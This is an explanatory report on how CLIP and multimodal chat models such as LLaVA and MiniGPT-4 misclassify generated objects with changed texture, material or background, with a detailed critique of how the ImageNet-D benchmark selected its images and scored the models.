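# How CLIP and multimodal chat models fail when texture, material or background is changed in generated images

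## CLIP, chat models and the two kinds of shift

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches images with text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and its image encoder is now a common component of chat models that answer questions about pictures. CLIP drew attention largely because its accuracy held up when researchers replaced ordinary photographs with sketches, cartoons or objects seen from odd angles. Researchers later made images of familiar objects with strange textures, materials or backgrounds, often using an image generator. CLIP names the wrong object in many of these images, and so do some chat models. How far accuracy falls depends on which property the researchers changed and on how they made and chose the images.

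### How CLIP names an object

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It was trained on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced the training procedure, which is called contrastive pretraining. For each batch of N image–caption pairs, the procedure computes the similarity of every image to every caption, then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N mismatched pairs score low. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, described the task as picking an image's caption out of 32,768 candidates. The term "CLIP-style model" covers any pair of encoders trained to match images with their captions, including Google's SigLIP 2, whose training loss treats each pairing as a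 separate yes-or-no decision.

Nothing in this training requires a list of classes. To classify an image, the user supplies the list afterwards, writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", and encodes the resulting captions. The predicted class is the one whose caption vector **t** has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector **v**:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_c) = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}_c\rVert}$$

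Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular class list. A made-up example with vectors of two numbers (real ones have hundreds or more) shows the arithmetic. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

| Caption | Caption vector | Similarity to an ordinary backpack (0.60, 0.80) | Similarity to a knitted backpack (0.28, 0.96) |
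|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a backpack | (0.80, 0.60) | **0.96** | 0.80 |
| a photo of a sweater | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | **0.96** |
| a photo of a ladle | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The model classifies the ordinary backpack correctly but labels the knitted one a sweater, because knitting has moved the image's vector towards the sweater caption. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) describes turning similarities into probabilities by dividing each one by a constant τ (the temperature), exponentiating, and dividing the result by the total over all classes. With τ = 0.1, the ordinary backpack gets 81% for "backpack" and the knitted one gets 83% for "sweater", so the model is at least as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

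### How a chat model receives an image

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides multimodal chat models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. A typical encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. For example, a 384 × 384 pixel image gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. In one common design, a connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

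The encoder is often CLIP's own. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) gives two open chat models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, as examples. Developers can train the connector first, with the encoder fixed, and then train the parts together, as in *IronViT* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026). That study attached seven encoders in turn to the same language model, with the same connector design and training data, and the average score over 22 benchmarks ranged from 58.9 to 66.4. None of those benchmarks isolates texture or material, but a spread of more than seven points from changing only the encoder makes it plausible that an encoder's blind spots carry over to the chat model.

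CLIP's failures need not carry over fully to a chat model. Zero-shot CLIP compares one summary vector with a set of captions, whereas the chat model has the patch vectors and a language model to interpret them. The chat model also answers in words, so its score depends on what the tester asks. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an evaluation on the ImageNet photographs, reports that results depend strongly on how the task is worded and which wrong options are offered. A chat model's score therefore can't be compared directly with a zero-shot CLIP score, even on the same images.

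### Natural shifts

ImageNet is the reference test for most of this work: its standard validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. A natural shift is a change between training and test images that arises from how real images were collected, and a model is robust to it if its accuracy stays close to the reference level. CLIP's reputation rests largely on five test sets, described here from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026):

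- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newly collected images of the same 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, among them cartoons, paintings, embroidery, origami and toys.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes that standard ImageNet-trained models get wrong.
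- ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. It has 313 classes and shares 113 of them with ImageNet.

Networks trained on ImageNet labels lose much of their accuracy on such sets. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows the contrast with CLIP in two models that score almost the same on ImageNet. ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet, drops 35 points, from 67.7% on ImageNet to 32.3% on ObjectNet. A mid-sized CLIP model drops 13 points, from 68.0% to 54.9%.

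Radford and colleagues measured this advantage as "effective robustness", meaning accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts. They found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. One explanation is that ordinary networks learn patterns specific to ImageNet, while zero-shot CLIP does not because it isn't trained on that dataset. The researchers tested this by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy over seven robustness test sets did not improve.

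The other explanation is the training data, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained CLIP on natural images only, and its accuracy on shifted data fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, which added clip art, paintings and other non-photographic images to a base set of mostly natural ones. This variety proved critical to generalisation, though the models still failed on some kinds of image. If CLIP does well on sketches because it was trained on many of them, its accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of how it will perform on kinds of image that hardly anyone has made.

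Natural-shift scores have risen considerably since 2021. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PE, a family of CLIP-style models trained at Meta, and compares it with SigLIP 2. The table shows the paper's zero-shot results beside those of Radford and colleagues, in percentages.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
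| PE, 0.1 billion parameters | 78.4 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| PE, 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 77.9 | 95.2 | 73.4 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| PE, 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 88.0 |

The parameter counts are for the image encoder alone. The smallest PE model's average score on the five shifted sets is about six points below its ImageNet score, while the largest model's average is more than one point above its ImageNet score. The larger models also take in images at higher resolution, so the difference may not be due to size alone. Huang and colleagues ran the largest PE model again in 2026 and got 85.2% on ImageNet and a mean of 86.2% on the four sets other than ObjectNet.

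Natural shifts still lower accuracy, but three of the five sets can understate the drop because they use far fewer than 1,000 classes, which leaves a classifier fewer wrong answers to choose from. The largest PE model scores 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, but 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. On the two sets that keep all 1,000 classes, its accuracy is 5.2 points (V2) and 8.9 points (Sketch) below its ImageNet score. For CLIP in 2021, the gaps were 6.1 and 16.0 points, so most of the improvement on these two sets has been on the drawings in Sketch.

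### Texture, material and background

An attribute shift is a deliberate change to one property of an image that leaves the object's class unchanged. The properties considered here are texture, the surface pattern of an object, such as knitted or freckled; material, what the object appears to be made of, such as leather or glass; and background, everything in the picture outside the object. A backpack that is knitted, made of glass or lying in a wheat field is still a backpack, and a person who sees it clearly will usually say so. A new texture can also bring a new material with it, since knitting implies yarn. For a few classes, such as wooden spoons, the material is part of the definition, so changing it changes the class.

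Natural-shift sets already include some changes of material and background. ImageNet-R has embroidered and folded-paper objects, and ObjectNet varies the background. But someone had to make or arrange each of those objects and photograph it, and Zhang and colleagues note that test sets gathered online can only contain images that exist online. CLIP's training images also come from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged when it released CLIP that the model generalises poorly to images its training data do not cover. On handwritten digits, for example, zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy, against 99.75% for people. Testing unusual combinations of object and attribute is a way to look for more such failures.

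Researchers use image generators in two main ways to change texture, material or background. The more flexible is to generate the whole image from a prompt such as "a knitted backpack" or "a backpack in the wheat field", as was done for ImageNet-D, a test set of generated objects. This allows almost any combination, but the generator redraws everything each time, so the object's shape, size and position can change along with the attribute. A second method keeps a photographed object and has a generator redraw its surroundings. The object's pixels can then stay the same and its label remains reliable, but this method cannot change the material. An older variant, ImageNet-9, pastes cut-out objects onto other backgrounds, and the results often look wrong. Rendering a 3D model gives tighter control than a generator, because the experimenter can replace the surface or the scene without changing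 the shape, camera or lighting, but the stock of objects is limited and the pictures may not pass for photographs. Cue-conflict images serve a different purpose. They combine the shape of one class with the texture of another to test which of the two a model follows.

### Reading an accuracy drop

Such tests usually measure an accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the reference images minus accuracy on the changed images, in percentage points. A model that gets 75% of ordinary photographs right and 60% of the changed ones has a drop of 15 points. Some or all of that drop may have causes other than the change in texture or background.

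The changed image may be unclear, with the object small, half hidden or badly drawn. It may also be mislabelled. In a generated test set the label normally comes from the prompt, but a generator prompted for a ladle sometimes produces a spoon, and a model that correctly answers "spoon" is then marked wrong. Wrong labels distort results on real photographs too. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, correcting ImageNet's labels narrowed the apparent gap between chat models and other vision models.

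Selecting images for difficulty can produce a large drop by itself. ImageNet-A, as Jia and colleagues describe it, includes only photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified while giving the correct class less than 15% confidence. Such networks must do badly on it whatever the images show, and part of CLIP's lead over them on that set comes from this filter. Jia and colleagues applied a similar process to generated images, using a search algorithm to evolve prompts for pictures of animals over eight generations and favouring wordings whose images misled a classifier. They then report 38.25% for CLIP on a task with ten classes. This result shows that damaging prompts exist, but it doesn't measure how often CLIP would fail on animals in odd scenes that hadn't been selected to cause errors.

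Selecting only the images that a model gets wrong also makes bad labels a bigger problem. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, of which 40 do not show the object named in the prompt. A model misclassifies 48 (5%) of the 960 good images and is also marked wrong on all 40 bad ones. A test set made only of these errors has 88 images, and 45% of them are faulty, compared with 4% of the original pool. People therefore need to check a set of hard generated images, and the accuracy on the unfiltered pool is also worth knowing.

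Testing the same model on images of the same object with and without the change is more informative. Human accuracy on the changed images also helps, because it indicates how many of them are recognisable. People get about 90% right on ImageNet-A, and the largest PE model now scores higher than that.

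## ImageNet-D: generated objects that CLIP misclassifies

ImageNet-D is a test set of 4,835 generated pictures of everyday objects, each made from a prompt that adds a background, a texture or a material. Zhang and colleagues tested three CLIP models on it, and each named about 22% of the objects correctly. But ImageNet-D contains only pictures that four other models, three of them also versions of CLIP, had already got wrong. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of OpenAI's model, did far better on the full pool of generated pictures, before this selection, than on ordinary photographs.

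| Test images | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
| Generated pool, background | 95.79% |
| Generated pool, texture | 94.02% |
| Generated pool, material | 93.75% |

This model therefore misnames about one in twenty of the generated objects, and its accuracy is only two points lower for materials than for backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues give these figures as their reason for seeking harder images. The figures are not in the paper's abstract, which reports accuracy reductions of up to 60%.

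### Making the pool

The 113 classes are those that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, among them backpacks, benches, ladles and plungers. The attributes come from Broden, an existing collection of images labelled with visual concepts, which supplied 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Zhang and colleagues combined every class with every attribute and passed each combination to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator, using three templates:

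- "A [category] in the [background]", as in "A backpack in the wheat field";
- "A [texture] [category]", as in "A knitted backpack";
- "A [category] made of [material]", as in "A backpack made of leather".

Each image's label is the class named in its prompt. The 113 classes give 52,884 pairs of class and background, 5,311 of class and texture, and 3,616 of class and material. The paper does not state how many images the generator made for each pair. The average must be above one, because there are only 61,811 pairs and a later training experiment used 111,098 correctly classified images from the pool. ImageNet-D is unrelated to an earlier dataset of the same name, which Rusak and colleagues (2022) built from paintings, sketches, clip art and other kinds of image.

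One possible reason CLIP finds the pool easier than photographs is that a prompt naming a single object probably produces a picture with that object large, upright and near the middle. ObjectNet, by comparison, has 18,574 photographs of the same classes, according to *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025), and shows the objects in odd poses and settings. The generator may also ignore part of the prompt. If it returns an ordinary backpack when the prompt specifies glass, CLIP can score a correct answer on an easier picture, and the ImageNet-D paper describes no check across the pool that the requested attribute is present. Wrongly drawn objects, however, lower CLIP's score.

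The pool also lacks a baseline, because Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy on pictures generated from plain prompts such as "a backpack". CLIP's 95.79% accuracy on the background pictures could therefore be a drop from 99%, or no drop at all. ImageNet cannot serve as the baseline because its photographs differ from the generated pictures in far more than the background.

### Selecting the failures

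Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only "shared failures", images that all of their chosen surrogate models misclassified. The final surrogates were CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model with larger 336-pixel input, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

The researchers chose four surrogates after an experiment on the background images. They selected images using one to eight surrogates and each time tested three models not used in the selection (CLIP ViT-B/16 and two chat models). Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, but the decline slowed after four. Failures of known models therefore carry over to new ones. The difficulty of ImageNet-D also depends partly on the number of surrogates, since the same generator and prompts would have produced an easier test with two and a harder one with eight.

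Selecting images this way collects the generator's mistakes as well as CLIP's, so graduate students reviewed the candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then assessed the quality of the labels. Zhang and colleagues showed them each image with its intended class and asked whether they could recognise an object of that class in the image, and whether the object shown could be used as one. A yes to either question counted as confirming the label.

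Each batch of up to 20 images included hidden checks: an easy image of the right object, an image of a different object, and repeated images to catch inconsistent answers. The researchers discarded responses from workers who failed any check. The remaining 679 workers completed 1,540 batches and reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the images.

The workers' agreement rate can't be compared directly with CLIP's 22% accuracy, because the workers only had to confirm a label, whereas CLIP had to choose it from a list. The second question is also generous, since a deep spoon could serve as a ladle. Still, if the sample is representative, faulty pictures can't explain most of the errors, because the disagreement is about 9% and the CLIP models get 78% of the set wrong. The paper does not report how many candidates the students rejected, or whether they rejected more for one attribute than for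 another. The workers were asked only about the object, so their answers don't show whether a "freckled" spatula has freckles.

After the check, 3,764 background images, 498 texture images and 573 material images remained. Some classes have many more of these images than others, and many combinations of class and attribute have none.

### Scores after selection

Zhang and colleagues evaluated 25 models: three CLIP models, 17 classifiers trained on labelled images, and five chat models, which were scored on a different kind of question. The table shows percentage scores for the CLIP models and four of the classifiers. In the model names, ViT (vision transformer) is a type of network, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the last number is the width of an image patch in pixels.

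| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Background | Texture | Material | All ImageNet-D | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.47 | 21.29 | 25.83 | 21.96 | 40.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 | 42.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 | 46.05 |
| VGG11, labels | 56.85 | 21.85 | 6.46 | 9.64 | 11.87 | 7.43 | 49.42 |
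| ResNet-101, labels | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 | 12.64 | 55.02 |
| ResNet-152, labels | 69.18 | 34.41 | 13.79 | 13.86 | 18.85 | 14.40 | 54.78 |
| ViT-B/16, labels | 72.14 | 34.79 | 10.49 | 16.87 | 17.63 | 12.00 | 60.14 |

Of the 17 classifiers, VGG11 has the lowest overall score and ResNet-152 the highest. Their accuracy drops by 49 to 60 points, compared with 41 to 46 for CLIP.

These drops measure how often a new model fails on images that all the surrogates misclassified, not how often CLIP fails when someone changes a background or a material. Of 10,000 images from the background pool, ViT-L/14 misclassifies 421, and since it was a surrogate, only those can enter ImageNet-D. The actual number is smaller, because the other three surrogates must also fail and the students remove faulty pictures. ViT-B/16 gets 79.36% of the selected background images wrong, so ImageNet-D includes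 at most 334 of its errors on the 10,000 images, or 3.3%. ViT-B/16 will also misclassify images that ViT-L/14 gets right, which the paper doesn't count. Its true failure rate on the pool could be 5% or 15%, and either would be compatible with its 20.64% accuracy on the selected images.

The filtering also undermines the paper's comparison with ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues note that models score higher on ObjectNet, where each photograph changes several properties, than on ImageNet-D, where the prompt specifies only one. But ImageNet-D was filtered for images that CLIP gets wrong, and ObjectNet was not. ViT-L/14 scores about 94% to 96% on the unfiltered generated pool, compared with 66.91% on ObjectNet.

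Comparisons between models on the selected images are safer but still imperfect. CLIP's lead over the label-trained classifiers is notable because three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should have biased the selection against CLIP. Differences among the CLIP models are harder to interpret. ViT-B/16 beats ViT-B/32 by 11 points on ObjectNet, but the two are level on ImageNet-D. Either ViT-B/16 has no advantage on these objects, or its mistakes are more like those of the ViT-L/14 surrogates, whose patches are nearly the same size, and so the selection includes more images that it gets wrong. ViT-B/32 leads by ten points on the texture images, which would fit the second explanation. The paper has no experiment that separates the two explanations.

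CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 21.90% on ImageNet-D, well below its scores on two older synthetic sets. It scores 85.16% on ImageNet-9, which has pasted backgrounds, and 40.62% on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet photographs by style transfer. However, ImageNet-9 has only nine broad classes, and neither comparison shows how much of ImageNet-D's extra difficulty comes from the selection.

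### Photographs selected in the same way

Zhang and colleagues also applied the selection to ImageNet itself, keeping only the photographs that the surrogate models all misclassified, and retested CLIP ViT-B/16 on them.

| Images | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.95% |
| ImageNet-D | 21.90% |
| ImageNet, shared failures only | 11.09% |

The paper offers this as evidence that generated images can match natural ones in exposing failures that carry over to new models, which is fair. But the result also calls for caution about the headline number. Selection alone lowers this model's accuracy by 57 points on unaltered photographs, more than the 46-point drop on ImageNet-D. Two chat models also score lower on the selected photographs than on the generated objects.

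The selection will also have included mislabeled photographs, and the paper mentions no human check of them comparable to the one for ImageNet-D. These may account for part of the eleven-point difference, so the control does not show that hard photographs are harder than odd generated objects.

A better control would have been plain generated pictures of the same 113 classes, put through the same surrogates and the same human check. If shared failures were as common among plain backpacks and ladles as among knitted or painted ones, the attributes would not be adding to the failures. If shared failures were several times rarer among the plain objects, that ratio would measure the harm the attributes do. The experiment would have taken little extra effort, since the researchers had already generated well over 100,000 images.

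### Which attribute hurts most

Background seems to be the hardest of the three attributes, judging by the scores after selection. Accuracy is lowest on background for 19 of the 20 non-chat models. The exception is CLIP ResNet-101, which scores 0.18 points lower on texture than on background, a difference of about one image. The gap is widest for CLIP ViT-B/32, which gets 18.73% on background and 33.33% on texture.

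CLIP ViT-B/16's 22.89% on texture is not clearly different from its 20.64% on background, because with only 498 texture images, sampling error is close to two points either way. Its 29.32% on material is clearly higher than both.

However, ranking the attributes by the number of hard images each produced gives the opposite order. The rates in the table below were calculated for this report from the published counts; Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

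| Attribute | Class–attribute pairs | Hard images kept | Hard images per 100 pairs (own calculation) | ViT-L/14 errors on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 113 × 468 = 52,884 | 3,764 | 7.1 | 4.21% |
| Texture | 113 × 47 = 5,311 | 498 | 9.4 | 5.98% |
| Material | 113 × 32 = 3,616 | 573 | 15.8 | 6.25% |

Background images make up 78% of ImageNet-D because there were so many backgrounds to try. For the same number of object-attribute pairs, material produced more than twice as many shared failures as background. These rates are per pair, not per image. Shared failures cannot make up a larger fraction of the image pool than ViT-L/14's own errors, so 15.8 shared failures per 100 material pairs implies an average of at least 2.5 images per pair.

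The calculation assumes that the generator made equally many images for every pair and that the human check removed the same proportion of candidates for each attribute, but neither assumption is certain. A prompt for a "ladle made of water" presumably goes wrong more often than one for a ladle in a kitchen. If the students therefore removed a larger share of the material images, the calculation understates the rate for material. The rates for material and background would be equal only if the students had kept a share of material candidates 2.2 times as large as the share of background candidates. A factor of 1.3 would close the gap between texture and background, so that difference is much less certain. ViT-L/14's errors on the pool, measured before anyone removed the faulty images, rank the attributes in the same order but with a smaller margin.

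The two rankings are compatible because they measure different things. The yield shows how often an attribute produces a picture that all four surrogates misclassify. The score after selection shows how often another model also misclassifies such a picture. For CLIP ViT-B/16, multiplying the two gives about 565 captured errors per 10,000 pairs for background, 723 for texture and 1,120 for material. So background failures are rarer, but once the surrogates share one, a new model is more likely to share it too. This may be because a background such as a swimming pool leads every model to the same wrong object, while errors on strange materials vary more between models. This is a guess, but it could be tested by comparing the models' wrong answers.

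Even the ranking by yield applies only to these lists. The average over 468 backgrounds includes many places where an object looks natural, and the 32 most misleading backgrounds alone would give a far higher rate. The categories also overlap. "Painted" is listed as a material, although painting a ladle changes only its surface.

### Which classes CLIP could choose from

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that CLIP can choose only among the concepts it is given, so a score from a list of 113 classes is not comparable with one from all 1,000. Zhang and colleagues give the caption template, "A photo of a [category]", but do not say which list they used. The wrong answers they print are tennis racket, measuring cup, "Mixing/salad bowl" and swimming trunks, which suggest but do not prove that they used the list of 113 everyday objects.

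*AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota) re-tested CLIP ViT-B/32 using only the labels that occur in the dataset and got 25.07% accuracy, compared with 21.61% in the original paper. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ViT-L/14 on the background images, also with the dataset's own class names. Its accuracy should be zero, because ViT-L/14 was a surrogate model and the dataset includes only images that it misclassified. The paper reports 17.6% in one table and 23.5% in another, but the first table lists 23.5% as the score of a variant called AlphaCLIP.

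Both re-tests gave higher scores than the original set-up would predict, which would be expected if Zhang and colleagues had used a longer class list. Different wording of the class names could have the same effect. A surrogate could also score above zero for reasons unrelated to the class list. A ResNet-50, which needs no captions, was among the surrogates, yet the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used as the baseline in another experiment gets 10.22% on ImageNet-D. The baseline's weights may have come from a different training run than the surrogate's.

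The uncertainty is tolerable for the selected images, because CLIP ViT-B/32 would still fail on three-quarters of them after a change of three or four points. It matters more for the comparison between ImageNet and the pool, which neither re-test covers, because using a short list for one and a long list for the other would explain some of the difference between 95.79% and 74.64%.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports an accuracy of 77.21% for ResNet-101 on the standard ImageNet validation set, almost ten points above the 67.66% in the ImageNet column, which comes from the ImageNet-D paper. Zhang and colleagues may have measured the lower figure using only photographs from the 113 shared classes, or with some other set-up. Using the standard figure, ResNet-101's accuracy drop would be 65 points instead of 55.

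Sahota also tested AIMv2, an image encoder trained to predict image patches and then caption words in sequence. A version adapted for zero-shot use reached 41.92% on the same list of classes, much higher than CLIP ViT-B/32, but AIMv2 is larger and uses finer patches. It was also trained differently from all four surrogates, so it may make fewer of the same mistakes.

### What CLIP sees instead

In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, when the background is changed, ViT-L/14's wrong answer tends to be something that belongs in the scene. It labels a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. There are no trunks in the first picture, so the water has presumably moved the image's vector towards captions about swimming. The background's role is less clear for the plunger, whose long handle and wide end look somewhat like a racket.

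In the printed examples with changed textures and materials, CLIP mistakes kitchen utensils for other kitchen items. It labels a freckled spatula a measuring cup and a painted ladle a mixing bowl. Nothing about freckles suggests a measuring cup, so CLIP might confuse these utensils in plain colours too, or the generator might have drawn a spatula with an unusual shape while adding the freckles. Telling which would require a plain version of the same spatula.

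Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to retrieve the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures from ImageNet-D. For background images, the retrieved photographs had either a similar background or an object that goes with it, but did not show the object in the query. The search compares image vectors without using captions or a list of classes, so for these pictures at least, the problem is already present in the image vector.

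The paper shows selected examples of these searches and does not report how often such results occur. Retrieving a pool for a picture of a bench in a pool is also not obviously an error, because the vector summarises the entire image and the pool takes up most of it. The examples do suggest that the object contributes too little to the vector when its surroundings are unusual. One can test this by deleting the surroundings and classifying the object again.

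## ImageNet-D as a two-choice test for chat models

Zhang and colleagues also tested four open chat models on ImageNet-D: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The chat models chose between two names for each object, so guessing would get 50% right. The best of them got 73%. The three CLIP models got about 22%, but they had to find the object's name in a full list of classes, so the two results can't be compared. The four chat models came out between April 2023 and January 2024 and are now outdated, but there appear to be no published ImageNet-D scores for any chat model released in 2025 or 2026.

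### The question and the scores

Chat models answer in free text, and a reply such as "a kitchen tool" matches no class name. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked "What is the main object in this image?" and offered two answers, the true class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest confidence. For the bench in the swimming pool, the options would be "bench" and "swimming trunks". MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both chose from the options, so the researchers could score their replies.

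The table shows the results in percentages. LLaVA-NeXT appears twice because Zhang and colleagues tested it with two different language models. The other three chat models use Vicuna 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

| Chat model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All ImageNet-D | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 | 16.81 |
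| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 | 29.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 | 17.13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna 13B) | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 | 13.93 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi 34B) | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 | 21.07 |

A fair comparison would give CLIP ViT-B/16 the same two-choice test. It would score at least the 21.90% it gets on the full list, and probably much more, because if it picks the right label from the full list, it would also pick that label over a single wrong one. Zhang and colleagues do not report CLIP's two-choice score.

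When the wrong option in a two-choice question is the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks highest, the model answers correctly exactly when it would be right on the full list. It would therefore score 74.64% on ImageNet and, since it was a surrogate model, zero on ImageNet-D. This assumes that Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong options for ImageNet by the same rule, which seems likely. If so, CLIP ranks the wrong option above the true class in about a quarter of the ImageNet questions and all of the ImageNet-D questions. Part of each chat model's accuracy drop would then come from harder questions and would occur even if the pictures were equally clear.

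### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a chat model knows the answer for a fraction *k* of the images and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

The correction lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 89.08% to 78.2% on ImageNet and from 71.95% to 43.9% on ImageNet-D. For the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy falls from 85.83% to 71.7% on ImageNet and from 64.76% to 29.5% on ImageNet-D. The correction doubles the drop between the two datasets, so these models lose 34 and 42 points instead of 17 and 21. CLIP loses 41 to 46 points, so much of the chat models' apparent advantage in the size of the drop comes from using a scale on which guessing scores 50%.

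However, the coin-toss assumption fits this test badly because the wrong option was chosen for having misled CLIP. A model may choose it with conviction. Let *m* be the fraction of images on which the model is misled in this way, and let it guess on the remaining fraction *g*. Then *a* = *k* + *g*/2, and because the three fractions add up to one,

$$2a - 1 = k - m.$$

The corrected score is therefore the share of images the model recognizes minus the share on which it is misled. LLaVA-1.5's corrected score of 43.9% could mean that it recognizes 44% of the images and guesses on the rest, or that it recognizes 72% and is misled on the other 28%. The published scores aren't enough to tell which is true.

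### Scores below chance

LLaVA gets 40.53% on texture and 36.28% on material, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance is unlikely to explain either score, because random guessing would score between about 45.5% and 54.5% on the 498 texture images 95% of the time, and the range for the 573 material images is slightly narrower. The corrected scores are −18.9% and −27.4%, so under the three-way split LLaVA is misled on at least 19% of the texture images and 27% of the material images. It gets information from these images, but that information leads it to the wrong class often enough that it would score higher by guessing. The 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT also scores below 50% on texture, at 46.67%, but this is within the range for guessing.

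LLaVA can score below chance even on photographs with no altered attribute, if CLIP has failed on them and supplied the alternative answer. On ordinary ImageNet photographs that Zhang and colleagues selected in the same way, LLaVA scored 41.43% and MiniGPT-4 65.22%. Even allowing for some wrong labels, LLaVA's below-chance score on images with strange materials therefore doesn't show that the materials themselves are the cause.

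The order of the options may also have affected the scores. The published template puts the true class first, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention shuffling. If they kept that order throughout, a tendency to pick the first option when unsure would raise a model's score, and a tendency to pick the second would lower it. LLaVA's 90.84% on ImageNet-9, the older set with pasted backgrounds, shows that it does not always choose the second option, but it could still lean that way on difficult images. Asking each question twice, with the options swapped, would have shown whether the order mattered.

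### How far a shared encoder explains the failures

LLaVA processes each picture with CLIP ViT-L/14, the same encoder that helped select the test images and supplied the wrong options. If CLIP mistakes a freckled spatula for a measuring cup, LLaVA's language model may well receive the same misleading signal. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT use the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, which also helped select the images but did not supply the wrong options. MiniGPT-4 uses EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, a separately trained CLIP-style encoder with about a billion parameters that was not used to select the images.

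The shared encoder fits LLaVA's low score and MiniGPT-4's better results on texture and material, but it fits LLaVA-1.5's results less well. LLaVA-1.5 uses a surrogate's encoder, yet its accuracy over the whole set is almost the same as MiniGPT-4's (71.95% against 71.96%). Between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, the developers raised the image resolution, replaced the single-layer connector with a two-layer one and added training data, including many questions with short answers. Accuracy on ImageNet-D rose by 22 points, although both models use encoders from the same CLIP family.

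MiniGPT-4 differs from the LLaVA models in its connector and training as well as its encoder. A module in its connector condenses the picture into 32 vectors for the language model, whereas LLaVA passes on the vectors for all the patches. MiniGPT-4's scores alone therefore can't show that the encoder caused the difference in performance.

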